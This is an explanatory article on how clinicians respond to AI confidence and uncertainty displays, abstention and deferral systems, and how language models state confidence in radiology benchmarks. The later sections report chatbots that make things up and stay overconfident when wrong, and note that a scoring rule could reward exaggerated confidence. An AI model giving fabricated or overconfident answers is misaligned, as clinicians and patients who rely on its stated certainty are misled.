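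These two mistakes can cancel out or reinforce each other. Suppose half the patients have a disease, and the AI has used everything the radiologist noticed and some things she missed. The AI's probability is then the best estimate, whatever she thinks. The table shows what happens if the AI gives a probability of 80%. "Half weight" means she takes the square root of the AI's odds, so odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1.

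| | She thought 70% | She thought 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 80% | 80% |
| She treats the AI as independent | 90% | 63% |
| She also gives the AI half weight | 82% | 46% |

If a clinician thought the patient was probably ill, the mistakes nearly cancel out, and she estimates an 82% chance of illness instead of 80%. If she thought the patient was probably healthy, both mistakes lower her estimate, and she still thinks the patient is probably healthy after seeing the AI's prediction. The mistakes do the most harm when the second opinion differs from the first, which is when it is most valuable.

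Although the experiment tested the AI's answer and its confidence together, and so does not show what radiologists would have done with the answer alone, it shows that giving them a probability is not enough to make them use it properly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. That conclusion is based on the average result and may be too strong for a hospital with a different system or a better display.

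### Was the added trust deserved?

Several recent studies have measured how clinicians feel about uncertainty displays. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, built a model that outlines infected areas on spinal MRI scans so that surgeons can plan how much tissue to remove. They used Monte Carlo dropout to map where the outline was uncertain. Nine physicians then assessed the outlines for 30 patients. Each physician saw the map for 15 patients and only the outline for the other 15.

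With the map, the physicians' average trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the time they spent reviewing it fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The researchers did not check whether the added trust was deserved, although they could have, because they had chosen ten good outlines, ten of medium quality and ten poor ones. If the map had helped the physicians judge the software, their trust should have risen for the good outlines and fallen for the poor ones, but the article reports only the average over all 30.

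The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines more highly when they saw the map (3.7 against 3.4), although the map did not change the outlines. The map may have helped them see that some outlines were better than they had thought, but it may also have made the software look more sophisticated. Trust rose most among the three residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, and they were probably the least able to spot a bad outline for themselves. Reviews were seven seconds shorter with the map, perhaps because physicians went straight to the doubtful area or because they looked less carefully at everything else.

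The map itself was informative. In the third of patients with the lowest average uncertainty, the model misclassified 2.1% of pixels, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest. With a cut-off chosen in advance, the uncertainty score identified about 84% of the unreliable outlines, but about one in ten of the outlines below the cut-off was also unreliable. In the physicians' test, the software had clearly failed for five patients, and the map marked the error in four of them. Duan and colleagues describe this as alerting physicians to the errors, but do not report whether the physicians noticed the four marked errors or how they judged the fifth, which the map did not mark.

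Uncertainty displays can also make people less confident. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need over the next 30 days and how many will be absent. Sixteen participants, made up of ward managers, their assistants and nurses, used a version with only the forecast, one with a shaded band showing its uncertainty, and one with both the band and the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Their average confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.00 with the forecast alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and the accuracy of earlier forecasts.

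Less confidence would be an improvement if the participants had been overconfident and now doubted the forecasts that were least certain. There is little sign of that, because most of them misread the band. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days had the most certain forecasts of care demand and the least certain forecasts of staff absences, the average scores with the band were only 0.38 and 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Participants could use a button on the screen to read that a wider band meant more uncertainty. Also showing the earlier forecasts helped them find more of the days with the least certain absence forecasts, but it did not help with the question about care demand.

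The band made no clear difference to the participants' performance, which is not surprising, because they could answer all the questions that measured performance without knowing how certain the forecasts were. For example, they scored 0.94 or more at finding the days that needed action, but the screen already highlighted those days. To test whether the band was useful, the researchers would have needed a decision that depended on it, such as whether to keep an extra nurse on call when the forecast was very uncertain. Scheduling is also quite different from diagnosis, so the study is mainly useful as a warning that health professionals may react to a display they do not understand.

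### Does a warning stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers?

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, looked directly at wrong answers. Their model classified blood cells and gave each prediction an uncertainty score, based on how well a second network could rebuild the image from the model's compressed summary of it. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike those in the training data. The method gives more weight to the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction and can show which parts contributed most to the uncertainty.

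Wang and colleagues showed each of five medical experts nine images with a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. Three predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance.

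That conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't show whether the scores had any effect, because no expert saw the predictions without them. Without scores, the experts might have agreed with 20 of the wrong predictions, or with only 8. The article also reports wrong predictions with high and low uncertainty together. If 2 of the 12 agreements involved high uncertainty and 10 low, the scores might have worked as a warning but also reassured the experts about wrong predictions that had low uncertainty. If there were 6 of each, the experts probably ignored the scores.

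The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the model uncertain, and said whether this changed their confidence in its prediction. Their confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong predictions with high uncertainty. But for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, it rose in 4 of 15 responses. In all four, the experts explained that the model was uncertain about the same features as they were. They may have taken this as a sign that it was reasoning well, just as a doctor can be reassured by a colleague who shares their doubts.

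Doctors can also use explanations of this kind to decide what to find out. In one example, a lung-cancer model wrongly predicted that a man had cancer and attributed about half of its uncertainty to his smoking. An oncologist commented that it was not enough to know whether he smoked; one needed to know how much, which a doctor could find out by asking him.

A display can reveal uncertainty without being designed to. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured heatmap but gave no confidence figure. Some heatmaps were stable, staying on the screen for more than three seconds without a break, while others flickered. The heatmap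 had been stable in 82.2% of cases where endoscopists corrected a mistake with the AI's help, but in only 37.5% of cases where they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

The endoscopists could have produced this pattern without noticing the flicker. If stable heatmaps were right more often, endoscopists who followed all heatmaps equally would also have made most of their good changes, and fewer of their bad ones, after stable heatmaps. To learn whether endoscopists used the flicker as a warning, researchers would have to compare how often they followed stable and unstable heatmaps when the heatmaps were wrong.

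Counts in the same article can be used to test whether the endoscopists followed the AI more readily when it was right. In 240 decisions, the AI was right and the endoscopist had been wrong without it. The endoscopists switched to the correct diagnosis in 86 of these (36%). In another 70 decisions, the AI was wrong and the endoscopist had been right without it, and the endoscopists switched to the wrong diagnosis in 20 (29%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, the endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69% to 74% with the AI, which was right in 85% of cases.

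The endoscopists' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. One group assessed videos with the AI and then the same videos without it, and became less confident but no less accurate. Roser and colleagues suggest that real-time confidence scores could help endoscopists decide when to follow the AI, but they did not test this.

The table brings these studies together.

| Study | Design | Sample | Signal | Outcome | Result |
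|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knoery and colleagues | Readings with and without a signal, apparently of different ECGs | 91 clinicians, 36 ECGs | Invented percentage for a STEMI | Accuracy | 73.7% with the index, 79.0% without |
| Chest X-ray experiment | Randomly assigned advice and explanations; no group without a confidence figure | 220 physicians, 8 X-rays each | Random figure from 65% to 94% | Accuracy | 88.7% with correct advice, 24.9% with wrong advice |
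| Agarwal and colleagues | Readings with and without AI predictions and contextual information | 140 radiologists | The AI's probabilities | Diagnostic performance | No average gain from the AI |
| Duan and colleagues | Each physician saw half the cases with the signal | 9 physicians, 30 patients | Uncertainty map | Trust and review time | Trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8; time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds |
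| Rollwagen and colleagues | Each participant used every version | 16 ward managers, assistants and nurses | Band around a forecast | Confidence and task performance | Confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94; no clear change in performance |
| Wang and colleagues | One group, all of whom saw the signal | 5 experts, 9 images | Uncertainty score | Agreement with wrong predictions | 12 of 30 responses |
| Roser and colleagues | Each endoscopist worked with and without AI | 22 endoscopists, 96 videos | Stable or flickering heatmap | Changes of diagnosis | Heatmap stable in 82.2% of good changes and 37.5% of bad ones |

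None of these experiments compared how many good and bad answers clinicians accepted when two groups saw the same answers but only one saw the model's real confidence. The effect of showing confidence therefore has to be inferred from weaker evidence, and it probably depends on whether the model is unsure, confident and right, or confident and wrong.

### When the model is unsure

Seeing that a model has low confidence should make a clinician look again, and some research outside diagnosis suggests that it can. Knoery and colleagues cite a flight-simulator experiment in which information about a system's confidence helped pilots avoid stalling. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study in which 17 members of the public estimated house prices with a model's help and seemed to think more analytically when they could see its uncertainty. They also cite a skin cancer screening task in which users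 relied on the model more appropriately when its uncertainty was shown as a frequency (for example, "wrong in 3 of 10 cases").

The medical evidence is weaker. The blood-cell experts became less confident in wrong predictions after seeing why the model was uncertain, but simply asking them to look again might have had the same effect. In the pathology study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, some pathologists missed the same cancers as the software despite the low-confidence labels.

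A warning that the model is unsure doesn't give the doctor the right answer, so it is most useful to doctors who can do better than the model on difficult cases, or who can order a test or ask a colleague. If a well-calibrated model gives a diagnosis a probability of 60%, a doctor who would be right in only half of such cases should usually accept it. She will make more mistakes if the warning leads her to reject it.

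### When the model is confident and right

Seeing the model's confidence could also help by persuading doctors to accept good advice. This may matter more than catching errors, because a good model is usually both confident and right. In the skin-lesion experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, raters were more likely to switch to the network's diagnosis when the network gave it a much higher probability than it gave theirs. The mistakes Agarwal and colleagues found suggest that radiologists do not switch often enough. A prediction with 95% confidence is less useful if the radiologist treats it as though the confidence were only 80%.

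In the chest X-ray experiment, high confidence appeared to make the boxes more useful to non-radiologists when the advice was correct. But the boxes were also more precise in those cases, and a tighter box around an abnormality helps regardless of the confidence shown. The best evidence for a benefit here is therefore people's willingness to change their answers, which does not show that they change them only when they should.

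### When the model is confident and wrong

When the model is confidently wrong, the display gives the doctor a reason to accept the mistake. Tschandl and colleagues showed raters faulty percentages, which lowered accuracy at every level of experience. The ECG readers were right only about 65% of the time with a high index, though difficult ECGs may explain that. In the blood-cell study, an explanation that matched the experts' own doubts sometimes made them more confident in a wrong prediction. None of these studies compared the same confident mistakes with and without the confidence figure, so we can't separate the harm caused by the figure from the harm caused by the wrong answer.

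However, there is reason to expect some harm. A confidence display is useful only if doctors respond to it, by checking more carefully when confidence is low and more quickly when it is high. A doctor who does this will check least carefully whenever the model is confident, including when it is wrong. She can't make an exception for these errors, because on the screen they look the same as confident predictions that are right.

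Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 60 with low confidence and 40 with high confidence. If doctors can't see the model's confidence, they catch 40% of both kinds, missing 36 low-confidence and 24 high-confidence mistakes, or 60 in total. If they can see it, they catch 70% of the low-confidence mistakes but only 20% of the high-confidence ones, missing 18 and 32, or 50 in total. Showing the confidence prevents ten errors overall, but doctors miss eight more high-confidence mistakes, so eight patients are worse off.

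If the same model moves to a hospital with different patients, more of its mistakes may come with high confidence, as happened with some of the chest X-ray networks. Suppose it now makes 30 mistakes with low confidence and 70 with high confidence. Without a display, the doctors would again miss 60. With it, they miss 9 of the low-confidence mistakes and 56 of the high-confidence ones, or 65 in total. The display now does more harm than good, even though the doctors use it the same way. At these catch rates, it reduces the number of missed mistakes only if more than 40% of the model's mistakes come with low confidence.

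The example leaves out the model's correct answers. Doctors will reject fewer of these if they trust confident answers, and more if they doubt uncertain ones. A hospital can use its own patients' results to check how many of a model's mistakes come with high confidence. To find out how its doctors' behaviour would change, it would need to show the confidence figure to some of them and not to others.

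## Should a model stay silent when it is unsure?

When a model is unsure, an uncertainty display leaves the clinician to decide how to respond. Software can instead withhold its answer, which researchers call *abstention*, or pass the case to a person. Some clinicians notice that their current tools do neither. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," said a radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026). The study draws on conversations with 11 physicians in Liège.

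### When is an answer worth giving?

Kompa and colleagues describe a simple way to decide. A correct answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and declining carries a fixed penalty in between, such as 0.2. If the model's most likely diagnosis has probability *p*, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. This is below 0.2 only when *p* is above 80%, so the model should answer at 85% and decline at 70%. In general, if the penalty for declining is *α*, the model should answer when *p* is at least 1 − *α*. For a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model should never decline if the penalty for declining is more than 0.5.

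The 80% rule treats all mistakes alike. Suppose that missing a disease does 4 units of harm, treating a healthy patient does 1 and declining to answer does 0.5. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* for answering "disease" and 4*p* for answering "healthy". Declining then does the least expected harm when *p* is between 12.5% and 50%, a range around the *decision threshold* of 20% rather than around 50%. Under the 80% rule, the model would classify a patient with a 15% risk as healthy, with an expected harm of 0.6 compared with 0.5 for declining.

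Developers who can't assign a loss to silence can instead set a target, such as 95% accuracy among the cases the model answers, and look for the cut-off that achieves it. Kompa and colleagues note that either kind of rule can be converted into the other. Both approaches depend on accurate probabilities or a good test of the cut-off. If only 65% of the diagnoses with a stated probability of 80% are correct, a model following the 80% rule will give answers with an expected loss of 0.35.

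### Who diagnoses the other patients?

Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. It then declines to predict for the 200 it is least sure about, 120 of whom (60%) it would have got right. Of the remaining 800, it is right about 780, or 97.5%. If each declined case counts as one-fifth of a mistake, the total falls from the equivalent of 100 mistakes to 60, with 20 from actual mistakes and 40 from declined cases.

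The 97.5% accuracy excludes the hardest cases, which clinicians must now diagnose without help. If they get 140 of the 200 right, 920 patients receive the correct diagnosis, 20 more than if the model had answered every case. If they get only 100 right, the total is 880, which is 20 fewer. A developer can often raise a model's accuracy just by making it decline more cases, so the figure means little without the number of declined cases and what happened to those patients.

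The penalty for declining therefore has to include the clinicians' own mistakes as well as their time. If they would be wrong in 15% of the declined cases and their time counts as 0.05 per case, the penalty should be about 0.2. If they would be wrong in half of them, the penalty is 0.55, and a model answering a yes-or-no question should never decline. But clinicians may be much better than the model on some of these cases and worse on others, so a single penalty for all of them can be misleading.

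### Deferral

A *deferral* rule compares the clinician with the model case by case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a system called CoDoC that does this for medical images. CoDoC is a small program that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI without changing it, which is useful because regulators or manufacturers may not allow hospitals to modify the AI.

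CoDoC learns from the AI's *confidence score*, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past patient. It estimates at which scores clinicians did better than the AI. For a new patient, it receives only the score. If it estimates that clinicians did better at that score, a clinician diagnoses the patient without AI. Otherwise, CoDoC uses the AI's answer.

Suppose that an AI gave 100 past mammograms a score of about 0.6, which it reports as cancer. Twenty of the women had cancer and 80 did not. Clinicians had correctly cleared 60 of the 80 healthy women but had also cleared 3 of the 20 with cancer. Deferring such cases to clinicians would avoid 60 false alarms and miss 3 cancers, so it is worthwhile if a missed cancer counts for less than 20 false alarms. The hospital has to decide how many false alarms a missed cancer counts for.

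Few mammograms share exactly the same score, and few show cancer, so these counts can vary a lot by chance. CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. An earlier method by Leibig and colleagues uses the cut-offs that worked best on past patients, but in a small dataset many cut-offs can work equally well. The two methods gave nearly the same results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better than the earlier method when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

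The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of women.

| Who decides | Cancers flagged, of 414 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 280 | 990 |
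| AI alone | 269 | 1,550 |
| CoDoC and two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 283 | 790 |
| CoDoC and two readers, set to find more cancers | 294 | 1,250 |
| CoDoC and one reader, set to reduce false alarms | 267 | 890 |

The third row is the most impressive. CoDoC would have flagged about as many cancers as the two readers with a fifth fewer false alarms, while the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. (Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, perhaps for a setting that matches the readers' detection rate exactly.)

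Two other claims are less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC can find more cancers than two readers without clearing fewer healthy women, but their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. In the fourth row, CoDoC finds 14 more cancers but raises about 250 more false alarms. That may be a good exchange, but it does mean clearing fewer healthy women. They also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than two readers while needing only 15% of one reader's work, but at that setting it would have flagged about 13 fewer cancers.

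CoDoC also worked with a different AI on mammograms from New York. It halved the number of human readings and reduced false alarms from 15.5% to 9.1% of women without cancer, while flagging the same share of cancers as the readers. However, the test included only about 30 cancers, too few to show that detection was unchanged.

### Can a better rule always help?

A deferral rule can improve on the AI only if clinicians do better than the AI on cases with certain AI scores. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays from 23,954 people at tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, where the X-rays were used to select people for a more expensive laboratory test. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had read the X-rays.

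For three of the systems, CoDoC raised the share of people without tuberculosis who avoided the laboratory test by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but radiologists had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. For the two most accurate systems, CoDoC brought no clear benefit.

The researchers then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two systems. They let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and chose the ranges using the test patients' own results, an advantage the rule would not have in real use. Even so, it hardly improved on the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying radiologists to read every X-ray that the software marks as uncertain.

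All these results come from simulations, in what Google DeepMind (2023) calls a "hypothetical medical setting". The researchers took clinicians' past opinions and assumed these would have been the same under CoDoC. But those clinicians had read every kind of case. Under CoDoC, they would see few easy cases and would know that the software had passed on every case they saw. This could make them more careful, more tired or quicker to suspect disease. Dvijotham and colleagues accept that hospitals need prospective studies to measure the benefit.

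### Silence in a working hospital

COMPOSER, a model for predicting sepsis, has come closer to everyday use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed the model to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021).

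Before it calculates a risk, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, it marks the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk. This can happen when the patient is unusual, someone entered a wrong value or many measurements are missing. Unlike the 80% rule, which gives no answer when no diagnosis is likely enough, COMPOSER can withhold a risk even when the network would have returned a confident answer.

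Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from emergency departments and intensive care units in two American health systems. The model marked about 20% of assessments as indeterminate when the patient did not have sepsis, and about 8% when the patient did. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had an indeterminate result at every assessment in the period when a warning would have counted.

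In one external intensive care unit, COMPOSER gave 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler neural network. Abstention does not account for all of this reduction, because COMPOSER also handles missing data differently. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Both models were set to detect the same share of sepsis, but the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which would mean that correct alarms fell by almost as much as false ones.

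Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego that began using COMPOSER in December 2022. If a patient's risk was above a cut-off, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases and left only about 6% of alerts unanswered.

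Boussina and colleagues report that COMPOSER was associated with a fall of 1.9 percentage points in mortality among patients with sepsis. But mortality was 10.3% in the 23 months before the launch and 9.5% in the five months after it, a difference of only 0.8 points that could easily be due to chance. The 1.9-point figure is the difference between 9.5% and the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for those five months without COMPOSER. A prediction above 10.3% is plausible because the five months included the winter, when sepsis mortality tends to be higher, but the result depends on how accurate that prediction was.

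Both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time, so the study had no comparison group from the same months. Anything else that changed at that time, including staff awareness of sepsis, could have affected the results. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, add that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew researchers were observing them. They also note that mortality clearly fell at only one of the two hospitals.

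The alerts may have changed which patients the study counted. It counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. If nurses and doctors ordered these for more patients with mild illness, measured mortality would fall even if no one's treatment improved. The count rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 patients a day. Winter infections could explain this, and the patients' typical severity did not change, so the effect was probably small if it existed.

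Showing whether abstention helps would require comparing COMPOSER with a version that always gives a risk. Even a randomised trial of the same design would not make that comparison.

### Alternatives to silence

Software can also look for more information when its prediction is uncertain. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER for this purpose. If the sepsis risk score is at least 0.75, the alert appears as usual. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and a separate calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The alert then appears only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

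In a test on 754 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while the share of sepsis cases detected stayed at 70.8%. The test did not measure whether patients did better. Still, this use of uncertainty is promising because the extra search brings in evidence the original model lacked.

Screening programmes can use a model's risk score to decide how many radiologists read a scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. The trial's favourable results are much stronger evidence than a simulation, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test letting the software make the final decision alone.

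The score also measured the risk of cancer, not how uncertain the software was. Two radiologists read the scans most likely to show cancer, whereas a deferral rule would give people the scans on which they are most likely to correct the software. A cancer that looks unlike anything in the training data could receive a low score, and under the Swedish system only one radiologist would read that scan.

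A model can also give graded answers that reflect its uncertainty. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts whether patients with a first episode of psychosis will recover enough on medication to count as in remission. It combines the predicted probability with an estimate of predictive uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout to give one of seven answers, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission". If the network gives a 100% chance of remission, the figure adjusted for uncertainty can be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

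Van Opstal and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists ignore the three "unsure" grades and rely on other information, such as a colleague's opinion. In five of six clinical scenarios, the model was more than 80% accurate for the roughly half of patients who had more confident grades. That accuracy is less impressive if most patients recover anyway. Of the 371 patients who completed the first four weeks of treatment, only 93 entered the next phase, which was for patients not in remission, so predicting remission for everyone could have been right for up to three-quarters of the 371. The data came from a single trial in which every patient began on the same drug, and the researchers say the model needs testing on other patients.

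### Does silence reassure?

A clinician may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. COMPOSER's alert appeared only when the risk was above the cut-off, so a nurse received no alert for either a low-risk patient or an indeterminate one. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat the two groups differently.

Suppose patients have sepsis in 10% of assessments. At the reported indeterminate rates of 8% for assessments with sepsis and 20% for those without, about 4% of indeterminate assessments would involve sepsis. An indeterminate result would then be somewhat reassuring, but a nurse who took it as an all-clear would be wrong about once in 23 times.

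In the mammography experiment that AuntMinnie reported, radiologists found far fewer cancers when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. The AI gave a wrong answer rather than withholding one, but clinicians can't tell these apart if both leave the screen blank. A message such as "No prediction: blood results missing" would make the difference clear and tell the nurse what to do next. Shashikumar and colleagues cite a study in which a message about unusual cases helped users correct a model's mistakes, but they don't say whether the users were clinicians. Boussina and colleagues studied patients with sepsis as a whole, so their results can't show how staff responded to indeterminate cases.

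### Do the remaining answers earn too much trust?

Doctors who know that a model stays silent when unsure have good reason to trust its answers. In the example of 1,000 patients, 97.5% of those answers are correct, but doctors might stop looking for the 20 that are wrong. If they would otherwise have caught 8 of the 20 and now catch none, 8 more patients receive a wrong diagnosis. The benefit of abstention could still outweigh this harm if doctors do well enough on the 200 cases the model declines.

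The experiments on wrong advice suggest that this kind of overreliance is a danger, but the software in them never declined a case, so they don't show whether abstention makes the problem worse. The CoDoC simulations can't show this either, because no clinician reviews the answers that CoDoC accepts from the AI.

### Who gets no answer?

A model will tend to decline more often for patients who are rare in its training data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a well-represented group and 100 to a poorly represented one. If the model declines 135 cases in the first group and 65 in the second, it declines 20% of cases overall, but 15% in the first group and 65% in the second.

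This may still be fair, because the second group could get better diagnoses from a clinician than from a model forced to answer. In the British mammography data, the AI gave women over 70 considerably more false alarms than the human reader did. CoDoC deferred more of these women's scans, although it never received their ages, and this removed much of the AI's disadvantage. CoDoC still did not outperform the reader for this group.

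Deferral helps such patients only if a clinician who is good at diagnosing them can see them promptly. If the next appointment is a month away, a model that declines to predict mostly for one group will make that group wait. Hospitals can check for this by recording how often the model declines for each group and how those patients fare. The lasting remedy is to collect more data from the groups for which the model often declines.

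### Confident mistakes

An abstention rule based on confidence, like hiding low-confidence predictions, leaves confident mistakes in place. These can become more common at a new hospital.

CoDoC is less vulnerable because it learns from outcomes and doesn't assume that a high score is reliable. If an AI was often wrong on past patients with scores around 0.95 and clinicians did better, CoDoC can defer such cases to clinicians. But it treats all patients with the same score alike, so it can't pick out the one whose diagnosis is wrong. It also has to learn again when the AI is used at a new site. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied the AI for British mammograms to women at an American screening centre, the AI did worse. CoDoC improved on both the AI and the readers there, but only after learning from the centre's own past cases.

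COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar patients doesn't depend on the network's confidence, so it can stop some confident mistakes, but not those about patients who look familiar. The network that apparently associated the upper right lung with a collapsed lung made its false reports on X-rays that may have looked ordinary. A check for unusual images would probably not have flagged them.

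## What changes when a language model states its confidence in words?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A doctor can describe a patient to one and receive a diagnosis, the reasons for it and advice on treatment, all in fluent sentences. The imaging and risk models in the earlier sections mostly return a number or a label, and their developers know how the software calculated it. When a chatbot writes "I am fairly confident", the doctor can't tell from the words whether they are based on any calculation.

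### Where does the confidence come from?

Developers can obtain a language model's confidence by asking the model to state it, reading its token probabilities or comparing its answers when the same question is repeated (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*).

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it to add a percentage to its answer. The model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of the text. The figure can still be informative, because answers with a higher stated confidence tend to be right more often. But nothing in the process ensures good calibration. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong, although asking for step-by-step reasoning can make the figure more faithful.

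Token probabilities come from an actual calculation. Suppose a model writes "pneumonia" as three tokens, to which it gave probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%. Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities and convert the result back, which gives about 71%, or an uncertainty of 29%. But these probabilities apply to the wording. If a model is split evenly between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each phrase gets 50%, even though both name the same diagnosis.

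Comparing repeated answers avoids this problem if the software groups them by meaning. If eight answers out of ten name a pulmonary embolism, in whatever words, the agreement is 80%. This takes about ten times as much computing. A model can also repeat the same mistake ten times, a weakness this method shares with an ensemble of networks.

Without any of these measures, the doctor has only the prose to judge by. A colleague who is guessing often sounds hesitant, but a language model can write equally polished sentences whether its answer is right or wrong. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes *automation bias* more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

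### How good is the stated confidence?

RadLE 2.0, a test that the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in July 2026, measures whether models leave a diagnosis to someone else when they should. Sixteen models each diagnosed 200 radiology cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4, with the option to answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The news report omits details such as the number of points for each level of confidence, which should appear in the full scientific paper that the lab has announced.

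With 2,000 points available for 200 cases, a correct diagnosis at full confidence must be worth 10 points. A wrong one at full confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong would score 400. A model that gets 100 right and 20 wrong at full confidence and declines the other 80 would score 800. This is why Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in the test, did not come first. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

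One weakness of this scoring is that a fully confident answer has a positive expected score whenever the diagnosis is more likely right than wrong. Under the penalty rule from the previous section, this is equivalent to penalizing a declined answer half as much as a mistake, and a hospital might want a model to decline much more readily than that. The middle levels of confidence could also reward exaggeration. If a middle level gained or lost 5 points, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 1 point for stating its confidence honestly and 2 points for claiming full confidence. A smaller loss at the middle levels would avoid this, and the lab may have chosen one.

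Models' accuracy has improved quickly since Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza (2025) presented the first version of the test in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The best model then diagnosed about 30% of cases correctly. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that the new model had reached 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. Both versions of the test are much harder than a normal day's work, so these scores are weak evidence of how models perform on routine scans.

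Models have improved less evenly at declining to answer. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved how often Muse Spark 1.1 makes things up, because the model refuses to answer more often, and that it was the best in the test at handing cases to a human. Grok 4.5 makes things up more often than its predecessor. The lab plans to add new models, so the ranking will probably change soon.

### Do physicians benefit from a good chatbot?

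*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the chatbot trial mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus a language model, GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

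*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the chatbot and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, so physicians with access gained about an eighth of what they could have gained by submitting its answers.

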